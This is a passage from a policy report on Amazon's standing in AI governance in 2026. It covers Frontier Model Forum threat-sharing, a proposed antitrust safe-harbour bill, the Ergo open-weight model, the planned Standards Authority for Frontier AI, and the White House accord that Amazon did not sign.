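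None of this shows that anyone has distilled Claude through Bedrock. Amazon and Anthropic work together closely enough that they could exchange such evidence without the Forum. The Forum would help most with a campaign that involves several developers and clouds, because neither company could see all of it. But the Forum could not make the whole comparison that the agencies recommend, because SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and the resellers are not members.

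### The request for clearer law

In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted companies to know when the government might have to disclose information they had shared with it voluntarily. He did not endorse a particular bill, in keeping with the Forum's policy against lobbying.

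Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies remained unsure, partly because a statement by federal agencies does not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress explicitly protected such sharing in 2015.

A similar bill for AI followed seven weeks after the hearing. Sen. Adam Schiff's office announced it on 23 July in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill would protect companies that share information or help one another against listed security risks, including distillation by actors from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. It would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. As Just Security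 points out, such a delay could otherwise look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which courts may treat as illegal whatever its purpose.

That part of the bill is also the easiest to abuse, since companies could present a commercially convenient delay as a safety measure. The bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department beforehand and to prove they acted in good faith. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, according to a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which lists Google among the bill's supporters. The Just Security article favours the bill, but its authors' institute advised the sponsors on it. By August the House had only referred its version to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*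 (2026).

### What nobody outside can check

The Forum has not published the agreement's text, any means of enforcing it, or how much information members have shared. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon must pass on a serious vulnerability within a certain time, or what would happen if it used another firm's information commercially. The Forum's May brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms but does not describe any in enough detail to verify.

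If firms share because they trust the Forum to keep the material private, that is a good reason to withhold the details of a vulnerability or the name of the company that found it. It does not explain why the Forum could not publish the agreement's general rules, or a yearly total for each of the three categories. The totals would show whether members use the system regularly, though they would reveal little about the quality of what is shared, and Meserole has advised policymakers to look for useful signals rather than volume.

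Amazon signed the agreement and belongs to the group in which the Forum has tested the sharing. A month before signing, it named the Forum in its safety framework as a channel for information about threats, so it evidently meant to take part. Amazon has not published an account of doing so, however, and no public record shows what it has given to the other members or received from them. The Forum has said that "member firms" have shared information, but this does not establish that every firm did.

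## Amazon's place among the members in 2026

Amazon was a member of the Frontier Model Forum in June 2026 and very probably still is. In his written testimony of 4 June, Chris Meserole named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had listed the same six on its membership page a year earlier.

A copy of the Frontier Model Forum's homepage from August 2026 names only the four founders, which seems to contradict Amazon's continued membership. But the page does not mention anyone leaving, and it features a technical report from April 2025, when Amazon and Meta were certainly members. Most likely, the page is outdated or the copy failed to capture two of the names. The Forum's jailbreak framework, still open for comment in December, also includes a statement from an AWS vice president, which would be odd if Amazon had left. There is no known report of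 a departure.

### From Nova to Ergo

On 17 June 2026, Peter DeSantis, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of its AI models and chips, told CNBC that the company's models had not been "at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding workloads. He hoped Amazon would be part of the conversation about leading models within the coming year, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

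Six weeks later, Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). This included Premier and Omni, two of the most capable models, and the tools for generating video and images. Amazon still supports existing customers but no longer prioritizes developing these models. Amazon's first full evaluation under its safety framework was of Premier, so the best-documented use of the framework now concerns a model that Amazon is phasing out.

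Amazon moved the resources to a group called Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel, who had joined the company in 2024 with the robotics start-up Covariant. The group was to have a new flagship model ready for re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference.

Amazon released Ergo there on 1 December. It is almost certainly the promised flagship, since Amazon distributes it under the research group's name. Ergo is an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), built for software engineering and agents that work through long, complex tasks. Amazon reported that Ergo ranks first or second on several internal and public benchmarks and runs twice as fast as comparable models (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

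Outside assessments are favourable but more modest. Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that Ergo scored about 38 on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That is above GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model that scored in the low 30s, and below Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger Chinese model that scored in the low 40s. Lambert considered Ergo the best open-weight model from a US company in some time. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game" without overtaking anyone.

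No safety evaluation of Ergo comparable to the Nova Premier paper appears to have come out in the first days after the release. One may follow, but Amazon promises in its framework to publish information at launch. The timing matters more for Ergo than it did for Premier because Amazon sold Premier through Bedrock, where it could filter requests and cut off customers who broke its rules. It can do neither once someone runs a downloaded copy of Ergo on their own machines. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, invited users to fine-tune and modify the model, and the Forum has warned that such changes can undo safety training. Ergo's licence includes an acceptable-use policy, but this deters only people who care about breaching the licence.

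None of this shows that Ergo is dangerous. A model well behind the frontier may fall far below all three of Amazon's thresholds. But an openly released model can't be recalled, so testing is most useful before release.

### Whether Amazon still meets the capability criterion

If the Forum required every member to have built a state-of-the-art model, Amazon would not qualify by its own account. DeSantis's admission covers the largest and most demanding workloads, where one would expect a frontier model to stand out. Ergo came out after he spoke but does not appear to have closed the gap.

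The Forum's definition is easier to meet, because a model only has to outperform those that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Ergo would therefore qualify in December 2026 if it outperformed every model in wide use by December 2025. That is a demanding test for an open model, and Ergo's rank among open models does not show whether it passes. The result could also depend on the benchmarks chosen, because Amazon designed Ergo for coding and agents, and it may do better on those tasks than on a broad index.

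Amazon's stronger argument is that it deploys other companies' models at scale, which does not depend on Ergo. The criterion requires the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, and Bedrock now offers models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Amazon also has the resources, as it expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. Stan put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $33 billion, about four times the total at the end of 2024, though a stake alone does not satisfy the criterion.

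One objection to this reading comes from the introduction to the same membership page, where the Frontier Model Forum writes that it seeks members with a clear ability to "develop and deploy" frontier systems. On that wording, selling other companies' models would not be enough. The criterion is more specific than the introduction, so it should probably take precedence. The Forum also admitted Amazon in 2024, when Amazon's own models were a weaker basis for meeting the criterion than its cloud business. But if hosting and money are enough, any large cloud company that resells frontier models could qualify, and the criterion does little to distinguish AI developers from their distributors.

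Amazon still meets the criterion as worded. It has a stronger case as a deployer than it did in 2024, but whether it qualifies as a developer remains doubtful.

It's unclear whether the Forum must check that existing members still qualify. The published criteria cover admission, and there is no known public procedure for reviewing or ending a membership. This matters because the definition of a frontier model changes every year, so a company that qualified with its own model can fall behind without doing anything differently. The three-year minimum, if it applies to Amazon, does not specify what the Forum would do about a member that no longer qualified.

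### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members have been planning a body with a more ambitious remit than the Forum's. On 16 September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that the companies were considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

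The companies had wanted federal oversight at first. They changed course after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

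The plan gives the Standards Authority several functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how companies should carry out voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certifying the organisations and individuals who audit AI developers.

The Forum works on some of the same subjects but does not perform these functions. It has published advice on third-party assessment, for example, but it does not certify assessors. It helps members exchange information about threats but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It advises on safety frameworks, but each company decides how to apply the advice. A body that specified how to carry out the Seoul commitments could have told Amazon whether its framework, which has no rule for pausing development, was adequate.

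In September, the working group had still not settled whether the Standards Authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that already does some testing. Some members of the group thought the Center lacked the resources to keep up. The group was also discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom nobody had yet approached. By early December there was no known report of a launch, though the companies' target extends into 2027.

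Amazon's position is unknown. The published accounts do not name it among the planners, and there is no public sign that it was invited, has joined or has commented. Membership rules were still unsettled in September. 李 reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to cover Meta or many other developers of open models, although the standards could apply to any of them later if their models became capable enough. With Ergo, Amazon is now a developer of open models too, so it might also fall outside the first round, but this is an inference from the general plan because the report is about Meta, not Amazon.

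### The White House accord

Amazon also did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September and which has already taken effect. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and originally had no timetable.

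The timetable came on 3 December, after officials met the signatories. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to announce by that date how they would introduce technical controls, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by the end of January to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

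The table shows how these lists overlap. It also includes a May 2026 agreement on government testing of models before release, reported in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

| Company | Member of the Forum | Named in the May testing agreement | Named as planning the Standards Authority | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
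| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Amazon is the only member of the Forum that appears on none of the other three lists. No single absence means much, since Anthropic and OpenAI are also missing from the May agreement and Microsoft did not sign the accord. Together, the three absences suggest that Amazon is less involved than most other members in efforts outside the Forum.

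### Why Amazon may have stayed out

Amazon has given no known public explanation for not signing the accord. The company almost certainly knew about it. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, also lists Bezos among the guests, as Amazon's founder. Bezos does not run the company day to day and may have had no authority to sign for it, but that would not explain why Nadella did not sign either.

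The accord may have seemed aimed at companies with leading models of their own. This explanation would fit Amazon after DeSantis's admission, and would partly fit Microsoft, which also sells other developers' models through its cloud. But Nvidia, which is known mainly for its chips, signed the accord.

Amazon may also have been absent in September because the process moved so quickly. Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft ahead of the lunch, so a large company's lawyers may have had little time to review it. This explanation is less convincing for December, when the White House still listed the same six companies.

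Amazon may also have objected to the accord's content. Its safety framework leaves release decisions to senior leadership and does not provide for standing outside oversight, whereas the accord calls for an external auditor and an independent board committee. Amazon has used outside reviewers, including METR for Nova Premier, but it chose them for particular evaluations. There is no direct evidence that this difference kept Amazon from signing.

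A general dislike of voluntary pledges is the least likely explanation, because Amazon signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. In March 2026 it also joined Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI in pledging that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

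### The criticism that bodies multiply

In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group separate from the Forum, the accord and the proposed Standards Authority, also proposed guidelines. It has more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In the report that 李 summarises, one person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that creating such organisations solves the problem of governing AI, and argued that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to respond to public concern. Nick Clegg, who spoke for Meta when it joined the Forum, has since become a critic of self-regulation by the labs.

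Amazon's record gives the criticism some support. When membership of every body is voluntary, a company can choose to join only the least demanding ones. Amazon's membership of the Forum did not require it to sign the accord, and no published rule would require it to join the Standards Authority.

The usual reply is that voluntary agreements come first and stronger rules can follow. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord "a start", and its text refers to possible future laws or regulations. The December dates also make the promises easier to check, because in January anyone can ask whether the six signatories have hired their auditors. That question is more precise than whether a Forum member has contributed meaningfully to its mission.

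The strength of that reply depends on whether anything does follow. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as if it were already sufficient. The three companies behind the Standards Authority did ask for federal oversight first, so it would be unfair to say they designed it to avoid regulation. But they modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, whose authority rests on federal law. That law requires most brokers to join FINRA and gives a government agency power over it. The Standards Authority would have no such legal backing at its launch, and Amazon could decline to join without legal consequences.
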